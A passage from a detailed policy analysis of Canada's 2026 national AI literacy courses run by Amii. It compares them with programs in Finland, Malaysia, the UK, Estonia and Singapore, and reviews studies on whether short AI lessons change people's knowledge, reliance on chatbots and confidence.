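| British Columbia | 11 |
| Saskatchewan | 4 |
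| Manitoba | 2 |
| Nova Scotia | 2 |
| New Brunswick | 1 |
| Prince Edward Island | 1 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 0 |
| The three territories | 0 |
| Unclear (a "Concordia University" that may be the one in Montreal) | 1 |

The consortium covers more of the country than it did in October 2025, when it had no members in Saskatchewan or the Atlantic provinces. Alberta, Amii's home province, is still overrepresented, with 19 of the 65 members but about an eighth of Canada's population. Several of the country's largest universities are not listed as members, including McGill, York, Western and Simon Fraser.

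Membership has grown more slowly since the federal launch than before it. Amii reported 61 member institutions in September and has since added four, or seven if it counts campuses separately. That is between one and three a month, compared with three or four a month between October 2025 and June 2026. It is too early to conclude much from this, because applications under the federal program opened only on 10 September, after the fall term had begun, and each institution has to sign a formal agreement with Amii.

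### Students enrolled and students taught

At the launch, Amii said its 61 members "represented" more than 900,000 students. That figure is total enrolment, and it may overstate even the number of students with access. Two listed members, AU Business and TRU Business, appear to be the business faculties of Athabasca University and Thompson Rivers University, so students in other faculties there, such as nursing, might not be covered.

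The federal goal averages 200,000 students a year, or 22 percent of the 900,000. If 5 percent of the 900,000 took an optional course, the annual total would be 45,000.

How institutions use the course matters more than how many of them join. Saint Mary's University made the earlier version optional, and Portage College decides program by program where to try AI material. Carolyn Campbell, president of NorQuest College in Edmonton, said in Amii's launch announcement that the federal investment would help ensure that "every NorQuest student" learns to use new technologies confidently. She did not say that NorQuest would require the course, and an optional module seems unlikely to reach every student. No member seems to have announced that the course is compulsory.

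Any completion figures would also need careful interpretation, because a college's records could mix instructors with students. Amii recommends the student course to faculty and staff, and Saint Mary's University opened it to both.

The teaching packages for particular fields may be behind schedule. Amii expected the first five to be in classrooms in the fall, but in November it still described the packages on its student and faculty page as under development. Amii may have meant the later ones, since the Google-funded program is supposed to produce 20 and Amii had announced only ten by June.

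### Quebec

No Quebec institution was among those named at the launch. When asked about this, Solomon's office said the course was open to Quebec and urged the province's institutions to join. The federal government could do little more because the provinces control education.

Language probably explains some of the absence. CEGEPs, the public colleges Quebec students attend between high school and university, could apply to join almost three weeks before the French version of the course was due. But Ontario's two French-language members joined without a French version, and McGill, which teaches in English, is still not a member. Quebec governments also tend to guard their control of education, though there is no public evidence that the province discouraged anyone from joining.

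The one possible exception is "Concordia University", the only name on Amii's list that could belong to a Quebec institution. It more likely refers to the large English-language university in Montreal, since the name matches and Concordia University of Edmonton has a separate entry. However, Amii doesn't give a location and lists other universities under more than one name, so the entry could be a duplicate of the Edmonton one.

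Mila, the national AI institute in Montreal, doesn't appear to be involved in the student course either. In the June strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote that it would expand Amii's training by "leveraging all the AI Institutes". Six months later, Amii's program page invites members to develop teaching materials with Amii's scientists but doesn't mention Mila's. Mila already works in French, so involving it might have been the easiest way to interest Quebec's colleges.

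The gap is large enough to affect the national goal. Quebec has a little over a fifth of Canada's population. If it has the same share of post-secondary students, about half a million students there have no access to the course through their institution, or somewhat fewer if Concordia in Montreal has joined.

### The first chapter for teachers

According to the Canadian Teachers' Federation, later chapters of the teachers' course were still in development in mid-October. In November, Amii described the course on its page for teachers as free and open to everyone, but the page did not list the chapters or show how many were out.

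The Canadian Teachers' Federation has also made the most detailed public criticism of any of the three courses. In June, it had welcomed parts of the strategy while asking for enforceable safeguards and a say for educators. On 14 October, with the first chapter available, the federation (2026) still welcomed federal money for schools but objected that the course encourages teachers to adopt AI even though the technology is "unregulated, untested" and developing too quickly for any training to stay current. It wants educators, students and families to set the terms for AI in schools.

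Developers test their models heavily, so "untested" is too strong a word for the technology in general. But those tests rarely measure whether a Grade 6 class learns more with a chatbot than without one, which is the evidence a teacher would need.

The French text of the statement from the Fédération canadienne des enseignantes et des enseignants (2026) discusses the chapter, which makes teachers responsible for deciding whether AI tools belong in their classrooms, which ones are suitable and where to set firm limits. The federation replies that teachers cannot reasonably judge the safety of systems that even their developers struggle to understand, and that the technology industry should have to supply ethical and effective products.

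Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different decisions. A teacher is the right person to decide whether a chatbot suits a lesson on persuasive writing, but she can't find out where a company stores her pupils' conversations or how its product responds to a distressed 12-year-old. A school board or an education ministry has a better chance of getting those answers, and a regulator could require them. If the course makes teachers think both decisions are theirs, the federation is right to object. But a chapter that asks whether AI belongs in a classroom at all is less of an advertisement than the federation's headline about putting adoption before safety suggests.

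The two also disagree about when schoolwork should be difficult. In the first chapter, Amii writes that AI can make some work easier or faster, but that sometimes the practice, decisions and sustained thought a task requires are an important part of learning. The federation asks whether this might always be true. Amii's "sometimes" seems more accurate. A pupil learns from drafting an essay about a novel, but probably learns very little from formatting her tenth bibliography. Such cases are difficult to tell apart, so a course for teachers would have to spend a good deal of time on examples. The federation lists topics for later chapters, including bringing AI into classroom methods, preparing students for the future and promoting ethical adoption, and it is not yet clear how much space this distinction will get.

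Some of the federation's evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites a finding that over 80 percent of teachers in British Columbia fear that pupils will depend too much on AI or lose the ability to think critically, but this measures teachers' worry rather than harm to pupils. The federation also says that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has attributed a decline in 15-year-olds' reading to greater use of AI and other digital technology. That effect is hard to isolate because phones, social media and pandemic disruption affected the same teenagers.

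Other organized reactions are scarce. National faculty associations do not seem to have taken a public position on the student course, and no province besides Alberta appears to have made an agreement with Amii for its schools. In November, Amii was still inviting education ministries elsewhere to contact it, and the Alberta partnership was the only example it gave.

### The public course in December

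In mid-November, Solomon confirmed in a podcast interview that the 90-minute public course would open to all Canadians in December, as Cole reported. He did not give an exact date or describe how the rollout would work, although Amii had already set it for 4 December.

As of 5 December, there seems to have been no announcement or news report that the course had opened. Amii may still have met its date, because it planned to start with community organizations, and a few libraries could begin offering the course without press coverage. Amii did not name the organizations in its September announcement, so people who wanted to sign up could not learn from it where to go. Amii has not set a date for the later version that anyone can take online.

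### AI agents for every student

Some criticism from people who work with students concerns the strategy's other promise to students, access to AI agents. In *Canada's Strategy for AI Adoption Should Start by Taking Students Seriously* (2026), Trevor Potts, a co-founder of Student Affairs Group and not an elected student representative, argues that the government treats students as a means of spreading AI through the economy. He wants AI literacy taught within each discipline and built into coursework and graduation requirements, and he warns that vague bans will lead students to use AI in secret.

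Potts wrongly claims that the strategy fails to acknowledge students' need for skills in spotting bias, misinformation and unsafe uses. The strategy lists almost exactly those skills. His criticism of the agents is stronger: he argues that handing out tools will not create trust, and that agents could help students only if they come with clear privacy protections, rules on disclosure and training in their limitations.

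Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promised in June to "ensure all post-secondary students have access to trusted AI agents", which it described as capable, personal tools. It did not name a supplier, a start date or a budget. Amii did not mention agents in its September launch announcement, and no announcement about them seems to have followed by early December.

The cost of the promise depends on what counts as access. Most students can already open a free chatbot, and some free products can carry out simple tasks on their own. If that is enough, the government could say it had kept its promise without doing anything. If access means a paid product for everyone, the government would have to cover more than 2.3 million students in higher education, by Potts's count. At a hypothetical bulk price of $5 a month each, their subscriptions would cost $138 million a year, more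 than ten times what the government is spending on all three courses in total. The real price could well be higher, since an agent working through a long task uses much more computing power than a chatbot answering a question.

The department did not define "trusted" either. Elsewhere in the strategy, it promises a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate AI models. It would make sense to certify an agent before giving it to two million students, but the department doesn't link the certification program to the student agent. It also wants Canada to depend less on foreign technology, which could favour a Canadian supplier even if students would prefer a stronger American product.

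A course can teach a student to check an answer or protect her data, and she keeps that knowledge when she changes tools. A subscription gives her a tool to practise on. It could also narrow the gap between students who pay for the best models and those who use free ones, which no course can do. But a subscription has to be renewed every year. Unlike a course, it would also require a university to decide whether an agent may log in to the system that holds grades and classmates' messages, who can see the record of what it did, and whether an instructor may forbid it for an assignment.

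It also matters which of the two comes first. Amii's published outline leaves out agents, so a student who received an agent tomorrow might not know which permissions to refuse, even after finishing the national course.

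## What other national AI courses have achieved

Several other governments have offered free AI training for longer than Canada, and most have published at least some of the counts that Canada has not. Officials often call everyone in these counts "trained", so it helps to distinguish four groups: people the program reached, meaning the course was open to them, people who enrolled, people who finished, and people whose knowledge has been tested. The last group is usually the smallest.

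### Finland's 30-hour course

The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology company, opened Elements of AI in spring 2018 to teach the basics of AI to 1 percent of Finns, or about 55,000 people. The free online course takes about 30 hours, according to the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics*. That is ten times as long as Canada's student course.

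Students cover far more in that time. *The Elements of AI*, as listed by Metropolia, a Finnish university of applied sciences, has six chapters and is worth two credits. Students solve simple games such as tic-tac-toe by mapping out the possible moves, use Bayes' rule to revise a probability given new evidence, and learn how basic machine learning methods and neural networks work. The last chapter covers AI's effects on society and how to judge claims about it. The chapter list does not include chatbots or prompts, the main practical subjects of Canada's course.

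The University of Helsinki announced in 2018 that 1 percent of Finns, about 55,000 people, had begun to study the course, but far fewer had finished it. By that December, 100,000 people worldwide had enrolled and just over 10,000 had taken the course, according to the university's *Artificial intelligence and climate change among the topics examined*. Even if all of those 10,000 were Finnish, they made up less than a fifth of the 55,000, so the target was met only if it counted people who had started.

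In December 2019 Finland offered the course to the rest of the European Union, with a new target of 1 percent of EU citizens. The table shows how much the counts differed by spring 2021, based on the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries*. The number who finished is calculated from a completion rate of 15.9 percent.

| Group | People | Share of EU population (percent) |
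|---|---|---|
| Reached (the course was open to them) | Nearly all of about 445 million | Nearly 100 |
| Target | About 4.5 million | 1 |
| Enrolled | 244,902 | 0.055 |
| Finished | About 39,000 | 0.009 |
| Tested separately on what they had learned | No published figure | |

These are early figures. The pandemic delayed the launch in many countries, and Spain and Slovenia had only just received their versions. Worldwide sign-ups have since roughly tripled, from 660,000 to more than 2 million, according to the Elements of AI course's own website. If EU sign-ups grew at the same rate, they would still equal less than 0.2 percent of the EU's population.

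Even the organizers appear to have confused enrollment with completion. In the same 2021 announcement, the university's rector said that about 2 percent of Finns had completed the course. That would be about 110,000 people, almost three times the EU total implied by the university's own completion rate. Either the EU count leaves out Finland or the rector meant people who had enrolled. The Finnish government's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans* supports the second explanation, since it says the same 2 percent had "attended".

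Completion is higher in Czechia, where 11,498 of the 37,288 people who enrolled, or 31 percent, have earned a certificate, according to *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong*, an announcement from prg.ai, which runs the Czech version of the course. Charles University adopted it as a university-wide course, and seventeen universities now use it in their teaching. That may explain the higher rate, though prg.ai does not report separate figures for students who took it for credit. Amazon helped pay for the Czech licence.

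If a million Canadian students enrolled and finished at the EU rate, about 159,000 would complete the course. At the Czech rate, about 308,000 would. Canada should do better than either, because a three-hour course is much easier to finish than a 30-hour one.

### Malaysia's first million

On 16 January 2024, the Malaysian government and the chip maker Intel launched AI untuk Rakyat ("AI for the People"), an online program in four languages with two modules, each of which earns a digital badge. Less than six months later, the digital minister announced that more than a million people had completed it, according to *One Million Malaysians Successfully Complete ‘AI Untuk Rakyat’ Self-learning Online Programme* from MyDIGITAL, the government agency that ran the program.

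The program reached about 3 percent of the country's population, partly because the Public Service Department made sure all its staff completed it. The education ministry also encouraged people to take part, and badge holders got free entry to the National Science Centre. Canada's federal government could make sure its own employees complete a course, but it could not do this for university students.

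A year later, the Malaysian Ministry of Digital's *Rakyat Digital* (2025) described the same million as "users" the program had reached. A person can be a user after opening one lesson, so it is unclear how many of them earned both badges. Saudi Arabia's count has the same problem. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Reaches One Million Citizens Trained in AI Through 'SAMAI' Initiative* uses "trained" in the headline but "registrants" in the photo caption.

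Growth also slowed sharply after the first million participants. By November 2025, the portal that absorbed the program had about 1.45 million participants across all its modules, according to Bernama's *More Than 1.45 Mln Participating In Free Modules On Rakyat Digital Portal*. The first million joined in less than six months, but the next 450,000 took about 17 months, even though the portal had added courses on subjects such as cloud computing and cybersecurity.

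In August 2026 Malaysia's government added a reward for 100,000 young people. After completing six modules, they can choose one of four premium AI tools, including Google's Gemini, to use free for three months, according to The Star's *Free AI skills for 100,000 youths* (2026). They learn about AI agents before they receive the tool, in the second module, which includes exercises in Copilot and ChatGPT.

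### Ten million British workers

The United Kingdom has the largest target of these countries. In June 2025 the government said it would train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and it later raised the target to 10 million, almost a third of the workforce. Companies make and deliver the courses for the program, AI Skills Boost, which range from introductions that take less than 20 minutes to advanced training in data science.

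The government set its target in workers but reports progress in completed courses. *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer from the science and technology department (DSIT), gives a total of 1,001,147 completed courses by January 2026. A worker who finished four courses is counted four times. The total includes courses from a separate government training initiative and courses that the 11 partner companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, gave their own employees. DSIT would not release figures for each partner or course, citing commercial sensitivity. FE Week's *AI skills hub risks copy and paste of past failure* noted the missing breakdown.

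Liz Kendall, the minister responsible for the program, told businesses that a total of 1.7 million courses had been "delivered" by April 2026 (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). At an average of about 170,000 courses a month, the total would reach 10 million around the middle of 2030, but the number of workers taking them would be lower, perhaps much lower.

The government's one count of people is the number of learners registered on the AI Skills Hub, its website for the courses. There were 65,965 on 24 April 2026, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), or one learner for every 26 courses in the national total. The two numbers need not match, because many people take the courses on a company's own platform, but the gap suggests that most of the activity happens where the government cannot observe it directly.

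The program costs the public very little. The hub contract has received £4 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which republishes parliamentary records. That is 40 pence for each of the 10 million planned learners. Companies pay for the courses, so the government has less reason to examine them. When a member of parliament asked how the government assesses training providers, a minister described monitoring and evaluation for "government-funded" courses. For AI Skills Boost, he said only that the government "continues to track delivery".

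The UK government checks the content of some courses against a benchmark for basic AI skills from Skills England, a government skills agency. People who complete those courses get a badge. This is more than Canada has, but a course can cover the right subjects and still leave a learner unable to do what the benchmark describes.

DSIT estimates an economic benefit of more than £7.5 billion a year, but calls the figure highly uncertain. It multiplies 10 million workers by the average worker's annual output, about £77,000, and assumes that training raises output by 1 percent. DSIT did not measure that 1 percent in people who took the courses. The estimate would also halve if only 5 million workers accounted for the 10 million completed courses.

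### Estonia's app for upper secondary schools

Estonia chose a much smaller group and is spending far more on each person. Its AI Leap program began in the 2025/26 school year for students in grades 10 and 11 and their teachers. The government started it with technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and Wise, according to Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative*. The state pays half the cost and private funders pay the rest. OpenAI is one of the partners.

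Estonia's AI Leap has no fixed number of hours. Students get a learning app, and teachers get a support program that the foundation in charge developed before the launch, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research (2025). By the end of 2025, nine in ten school leaders had taken part in training, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The app became available to all students only after that, in late January 2026. About 900 students had tried it the previous autumn, and they liked that it asked them questions instead of giving them answers.

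GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers were taking part by March. The original plan was for 3,000 teachers. Only 7,700 students had activated an account, and just under half of those used the app each week. So after about two months, fewer than one in five students in the program used the app regularly, even though it was free and teachers had been trained. According to Apolitical, nobody yet knows whether the students are learning more.

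Estonia's AI Leap program had a budget of €3.2 million for the first year and €6 million for 2026, according to *Estonia expands AI in schools with ChatGPT Edu rollout*, which cites the Financial Times. The program was to reach nearly 58,000 students and 5,000 teachers by 2027, as it expanded to vocational schools and new grade 10 students, according to e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025*. Together, the two budgets come to about €146 a person, more than 15 times what Canada plans to spend per person. Estonia's figure is higher partly because it covers the AI tool as well as the training.

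### Singapore's courses with six months of tools

Singapore's new scheme started on 16 September 2026, a week after Canada's, but the country was already subsidizing AI training. In 2025, more than 105,000 people took 137,000 places in about 1,600 AI-related courses, or 1.3 places per person, according to the Singapore Ministry of Education's *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026). The British government does not count people and places separately, but at the same ratio, the 1.7 million British courses would represent about 1.3 million workers.

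The ministry has no target for how many workers should take AI training, but it encourages people to take it by offering fee subsidies and a personal training credit. *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre* (Tan, 2026) reports that under the new scheme, citizens aged 18 and over can also get six months of a premium tool such as ChatGPT Plus if they attend one of more than 200 selected courses, offered by about 30 training providers. A free 12-question self-assessment, made with the Singapore Institute of Technology, places people at one of three levels of readiness and gives beginners and advanced users different advice on what to study.

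Singapore also planned its evaluation before the tools were available. In May 2026 Fadli Fawzi, a member of parliament, asked how the government would judge whether the free subscriptions had worked. The manpower ministry said it would look at how many people take up the subscriptions, how they use the tools and whether they continue after the six months, according to Human Resources Online. It may also survey users about their confidence and whether they feel able to apply AI at work. An existing survey of course outcomes will cover the selected courses.

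These measures would show whether people practise, which Canada has no plan to find out, but not whether they use AI well. When someone renews a subscription after the free period, the company selling it benefits whether that person has become skilled or merely dependent.

### Canada beside the others

| Program | Hours of study | Cost per planned learner | Access to AI tools | Teacher support | Published evaluation |
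|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's initiative | 3 for students, about 1.5 for the public | About $12 | Promised separately, no date | Online course, with classroom kits for some | None yet |
| Finland's Elements of AI | About 30 | Not stated | None | Not aimed at schools | Enrolment and completion |
| Malaysia's AI untuk Rakyat | Two modules at first, six for the 2026 offer | Not stated | Three months for 100,000 young people | Not aimed at schools | Counts of users |
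| UK's AI Skills Boost | From under 20 minutes | About £0.40 in public money for the hub | None announced | Not aimed at schools | Courses completed |
| Estonia's AI Leap | No fixed number | About €146, half of it public | Learning app for students | Training for teachers and school leaders | Accounts and weekly use |
| Singapore's training | Varies by course | Not stated | Six months with selected courses | Not aimed at schools | People and places, with more planned for the tools |

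The cost figures cover different things, so they are a poor guide to value for money. The British figure excludes any spending by the companies, and Canada's excludes Google's earlier grant.

Canada is not unusual in relying on a technology company. If anything, Amii has kept more control over the teaching than the British government, which leaves the courses to firms that sell AI.

Canada is less typical in offering one fixed course to so many people without a tool to practise on. Malaysia and Singapore offer the tool as a reward for training, so people train before they get it. Canada could do the same with the agents it has promised by giving students access once they finish Essentials for Students, but it would first need to add a lesson on agents to the course.

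None of the programs has published results from testing what its learners knew before and after the course, so the comparison cannot show which country's learners understand AI best. It can show which designs governments have managed to run, how many people signed up and sometimes how many finished.

### Did the courses increase AI use?

Finland seems to offer the best evidence that a national course leads to wider use of AI, but the link is uncertain. Finland has the oldest program, and the Nordic countries are well ahead of Canada in business adoption. However, only about 2 percent of Finns had taken part by 2021, and the 250 Finnish companies that had used the course to train employees by 2023 were a tiny share of the country's firms. A few well-placed managers could have disproportionate influence, but Finland's businesses also had other advantages, such as a highly educated workforce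 and good digital services, which could explain both the popularity of the course and the use of AI.

The timing of the rise in AI use doesn't show that Finland's course caused it either. Chatbots became popular and much more capable after 2022, and AI use rose in countries with and without a national course. The course also didn't leave Finns especially trusting of AI, according to the Melbourne survey.

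Only 0.055 percent of the population enrolled in the course after its European launch, so even a large effect on each learner would be far too small to see in national statistics. With higher enrollment, the launch could have provided a better test, because Latvia received the course in May 2020 and Spain almost a year later. A researcher could then compare how AI use changed in countries that got it early and late.

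DSIT estimates that AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the UK economy in 2030, using scenarios in which adoption reaches 30, 47 or 60 percent by 2034. The fastest scenario reaches the same level in the same year as Canada's business target. DSIT assumes how quickly adoption grows and calculates the gains from that, without including training, so the estimate doesn't show whether courses contribute to those gains.

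## Whether short courses change what people know and do

Studies of short AI lessons have usually involved a few hundred people or fewer, far fewer than any national program. None of the studies below tested Amii's courses. They suggest that an hour or two of teaching can change how people use a chatbot, but their results are mixed on whether it helps people recognize a wrong answer. The evidence that knowing more about AI leads people to use it more is even weaker.

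### Knowledge gains in tests and in self-ratings

People tend to score higher on AI questions after a short lesson. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with static reading material, testing participants before and after on four topics that included fairness and large language models. Both formats improved scores, though the gains varied by topic, and the simulations were at least as effective overall. This suggests that a cheap online course could teach some of the basics with plain text and pictures.

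But the result depends on the test. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed trainees in a robotics program who also took lessons on using AI. Their scores rose clearly on the quizzes after each unit but did not rise significantly on two separate tests of AI literacy. The first of the two cohorts had only 13 trainees, so the tests could easily have missed a modest gain. A simpler explanation is that each quiz covered what the unit had just taught. The quiz at the end of Amii's student course would have the same weakness if Amii used it as evidence of AI literacy.

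Many courses ask students to rate themselves instead of testing them, and the gains then look very large. In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), students' average self-rating for crediting AI's help correctly rose from 2.12 to 4.12, or 2.4 standard deviations. Their self-rating for detecting made-up AI output rose by 1.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and education researchers would usually call a gain of 0.8 large.

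*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), about a course at the University of Texas, used a different kind of self-rating. At the end of the course, 145 participants rated their current skill and, from memory, their skill at the start. Average ratings rose on all ten questions. Asking for both ratings at the end makes sense because beginners often don't know how little they know. However, people who have just spent weeks on a course have a motive to underrate their earlier skill.

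A comparison group gives better evidence of a course's effect, but self-ratings still don't test what people know. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment with 313 American adults recruited in December 2025. Those who played the part of a language model going through its training then reported higher AI literacy than the control group, with an average score of 55.2 compared with 51.4. This difference of almost 0.6 standard deviations is much smaller than the gains in courses that only compared participants' ratings before and after.

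This made-up example shows how students' ratings of their own skill can differ from their test results. Two students rate from 1 to 5 how well they can spot false chatbot answers, then look for ten planted errors. They repeat both steps after a course.

| | Rating before | Rating after | Errors caught before | Errors caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Luc | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

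Nadia has learned how convincing a false answer can be, so she catches more errors and trusts herself less. Luc has learned the vocabulary and feels comfortable with the subject, but he is no better at finding errors. A survey that measured only confidence would show more improvement for Luc than for Nadia.

Something similar seems to happen with real students. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, had 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 solve science problems with a chatbot. The pupils had already answered a questionnaire about how well they knew ChatGPT's limits and how useful and reliable they found it. Their answers had practically no correlation with their scores (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). The questionnaire had not been validated for this age group, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

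There is much less evidence on whether any gain lasts. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils two days after a workshop and left retention to future research. A Canadian student who takes the three-hour course in her first week of university may not apply for a professional job for four years. By then she will have forgotten some of the course, and the technology will have changed. General habits, such as opening the source behind a claim, are more likely to stay useful than instructions for a particular chatbot, but a test after two days can't show whether students keep them.

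### A workshop that changed how pupils used a chatbot

The French study is the most encouraging for Canada because its two-hour workshop was about as long as Amii's courses and the researchers watched what pupils did. Pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt. They did not practise on the science problems used in the later test.

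In the test, each pupil had six problems, each with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts were good and three left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop group (76 pupils) | Comparison group (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
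| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who had taken the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They asked follow-up questions about twice as often, which was the largest change. They were not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones, so Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had.

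The gain in the final score was small, about 0.3 standard deviations, and other differences between the groups could account for some of it. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so one group may already have been better at science. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were weaker or less motivated, excluding them made the workshop look more effective than it was.

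Clerc and colleagues also did not test whether pupils could check a fact against an outside source or decide when not to use AI, two skills that the Canadian government wants people to have.

### When warnings cause too much distrust

A short intervention tested in a randomized experiment in Estonia was less successful. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some students in their last year of high school a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong half the time. They followed the wrong advice in 52.1 percent of cases, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, students who had read the text ignored more of the correct advice.

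Two German experiments had a similar result. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with the help of an AI system that got worse during the experiment. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, published by TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University.

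People who rely on AI can make two mistakes, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. A general warning may make the first mistake less common but the second more common. A lesson improves people's judgment only if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Too much distrust does more harm the more often the AI is right. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times out of 100, and a course makes students reject an extra 10 of those answers at random. On average, they avoid one wrong answer and lose nine right ones. This could still be worthwhile if the wrong answer was a drug dose and the right ones were dinner recipes. But as AI gets more accurate, general suspicion becomes a worse strategy, and students find it harder to stay alert for the few remaining errors.

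The difference between the French and Estonian results may come from practice. The French pupils spent part of their two hours trying prompts and criticizing answers, while the Estonian students read a text. But the tasks and ages also differed, so two studies can't show that practice was the cause. If it was, the time Amii's students spend judging real answers matters more than the total length of the course.

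Telling people to try harder is probably not enough. In an experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions they asked. People answered 27 percent of the questions correctly without AI and 9 percent with it. Paying them for accuracy raised their accuracy with AI to 16 percent, still well below their accuracy without it. A better model would have helped more often, so these figures overstate the harm in everyday use, but they do show how readily people give up a correct answer of their own.

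Knowing the subject seems to help people judge when to rely on AI. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at deciding when to rely on a chatbot's advice, when they could use that knowledge to evaluate it. The correlation was moderate (0.37). This finding supports the idea behind Amii's packages for nursing, biology and other fields. However, nothing the researchers measured before the task predicted which students would rely on the chatbot too much.

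### Do people who know more about AI overrate themselves?

AI training could also make people overconfident. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 Americans 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test and had them consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, participants got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. They overestimated their scores by more when they rated their technical understanding of AI higher, and the same pattern appeared in a second experiment.

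This finding is weaker than it sounds, though it has attracted attention because it seems to make AI literacy a handicap. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so technical understanding accounted for only about 4 percent of the differences in overestimation. Participants rated their own understanding, and people who think well of themselves in one respect often do in others. In the first experiment, they gave these ratings after answering the logic questions, so those who believed they had done well may have rated themselves higher.

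Using AI probably did not cause the overestimation either. In the second experiment, the 207 people who worked without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the 245 who used it.

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) points slightly in the opposite direction. In its survey of about 380 students, those who depended heavily on chatbots felt more capable, but this link was weaker among students with higher AI literacy. The effect was tiny, explaining less than 1 percent of the differences between students. Neither study tested a course, so neither shows whether teaching people about AI makes them more or less realistic about their abilities.

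The overestimation is still a practical problem for a short course. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a release about the logic experiments, reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. People who believe they got 16 or 17 answers out of 20 right have little reason to ask again. A lesson could show students their own errors in a few minutes by having them do a short exercise, guess their scores and then mark it.

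### Lower literacy and greater enthusiasm

People who understood AI less were more inclined to use it in the best-known research on the subject, Tully, Longoni and Appel's *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). The Canadian government expects the opposite, as most people seem to. The researchers ran seven studies of this inclination, which they call receptivity. All but one, which compared countries, measured literacy with a scored test of either 25 questions that the researchers developed or 17 that chatbots wrote for them.

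The table covers the five of these studies that used a single group of people. The last column gives the share of the variation in receptivity that test scores could account for, calculated from the published statistics. In all five, people with lower scores were more receptive.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Explained by test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 American undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | 5% |
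| 401 online participants | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool over six months | 8% |
| 1,006 adults, representative of the US | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four positive statements about AI products and companies | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online participants | Preference for AI over a person for 26 tasks | 4% |

The pattern is consistent, but the effects are modest, and close to zero in one case. Among the undergraduates, a student who got ten more questions right than another was about half a point less willing to use a chatbot, on a five-point scale from not using it to submitting its work unedited. A teacher might see that as better judgment rather than a lack of receptivity.

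Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. A person who doesn't know how a language model works may be amazed that it can write a love poem, which seems to require feelings. Someone who knows that the model draws on patterns in text is less amazed and less eager to use it. In their surveys, people with lower scores were more likely to agree that AI seemed magical and to feel awe. They were keener on AI even though they feared it more and thought it less capable, or no more capable.

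The seventh study tested this explanation by changing the tasks. Half of the 1,006 participants considered work that seems to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and the others considered work that does not, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People with lower scores were again more willing to use AI for the first kind of task, but people with higher scores were more willing to use it for the second. The title of the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) is therefore too broad, because the relationship between scores and willingness to use AI depends on the task.

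Tully and colleagues considered literacy hard to change in a short time, so they measured what people already knew instead of teaching them. Their results therefore don't show what a course would do. People with high and low scores could also differ in other ways that affect their interest in AI, although the result held in one study after the researchers accounted for general knowledge, attitudes to technology, gender and desire for independence. The researchers warn that educating the public could make AI less appealing by making it seem less magical, and they call for research to test this.

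In the Melbourne survey, by contrast, people who reported some training trusted AI more than those who reported none. The results may differ because the Melbourne team asked people how much they knew, while Tully and colleagues tested them.

For Canada, the effect on each kind of task matters more than the average effect. Much of what businesses might use AI for, such as sorting invoices, forecasting demand or finding a clause in a contract, looks like the second kind of task, where people who knew more were keener to use it. If courses cause a similar pattern, they could make an accountant more willing to automate data entry and a student less willing to let a chatbot write an essay. Both would be good results under the government's definition of literacy, which includes deciding where AI belongs. But the two changes could cancel out in a survey that only measured whether people use AI.

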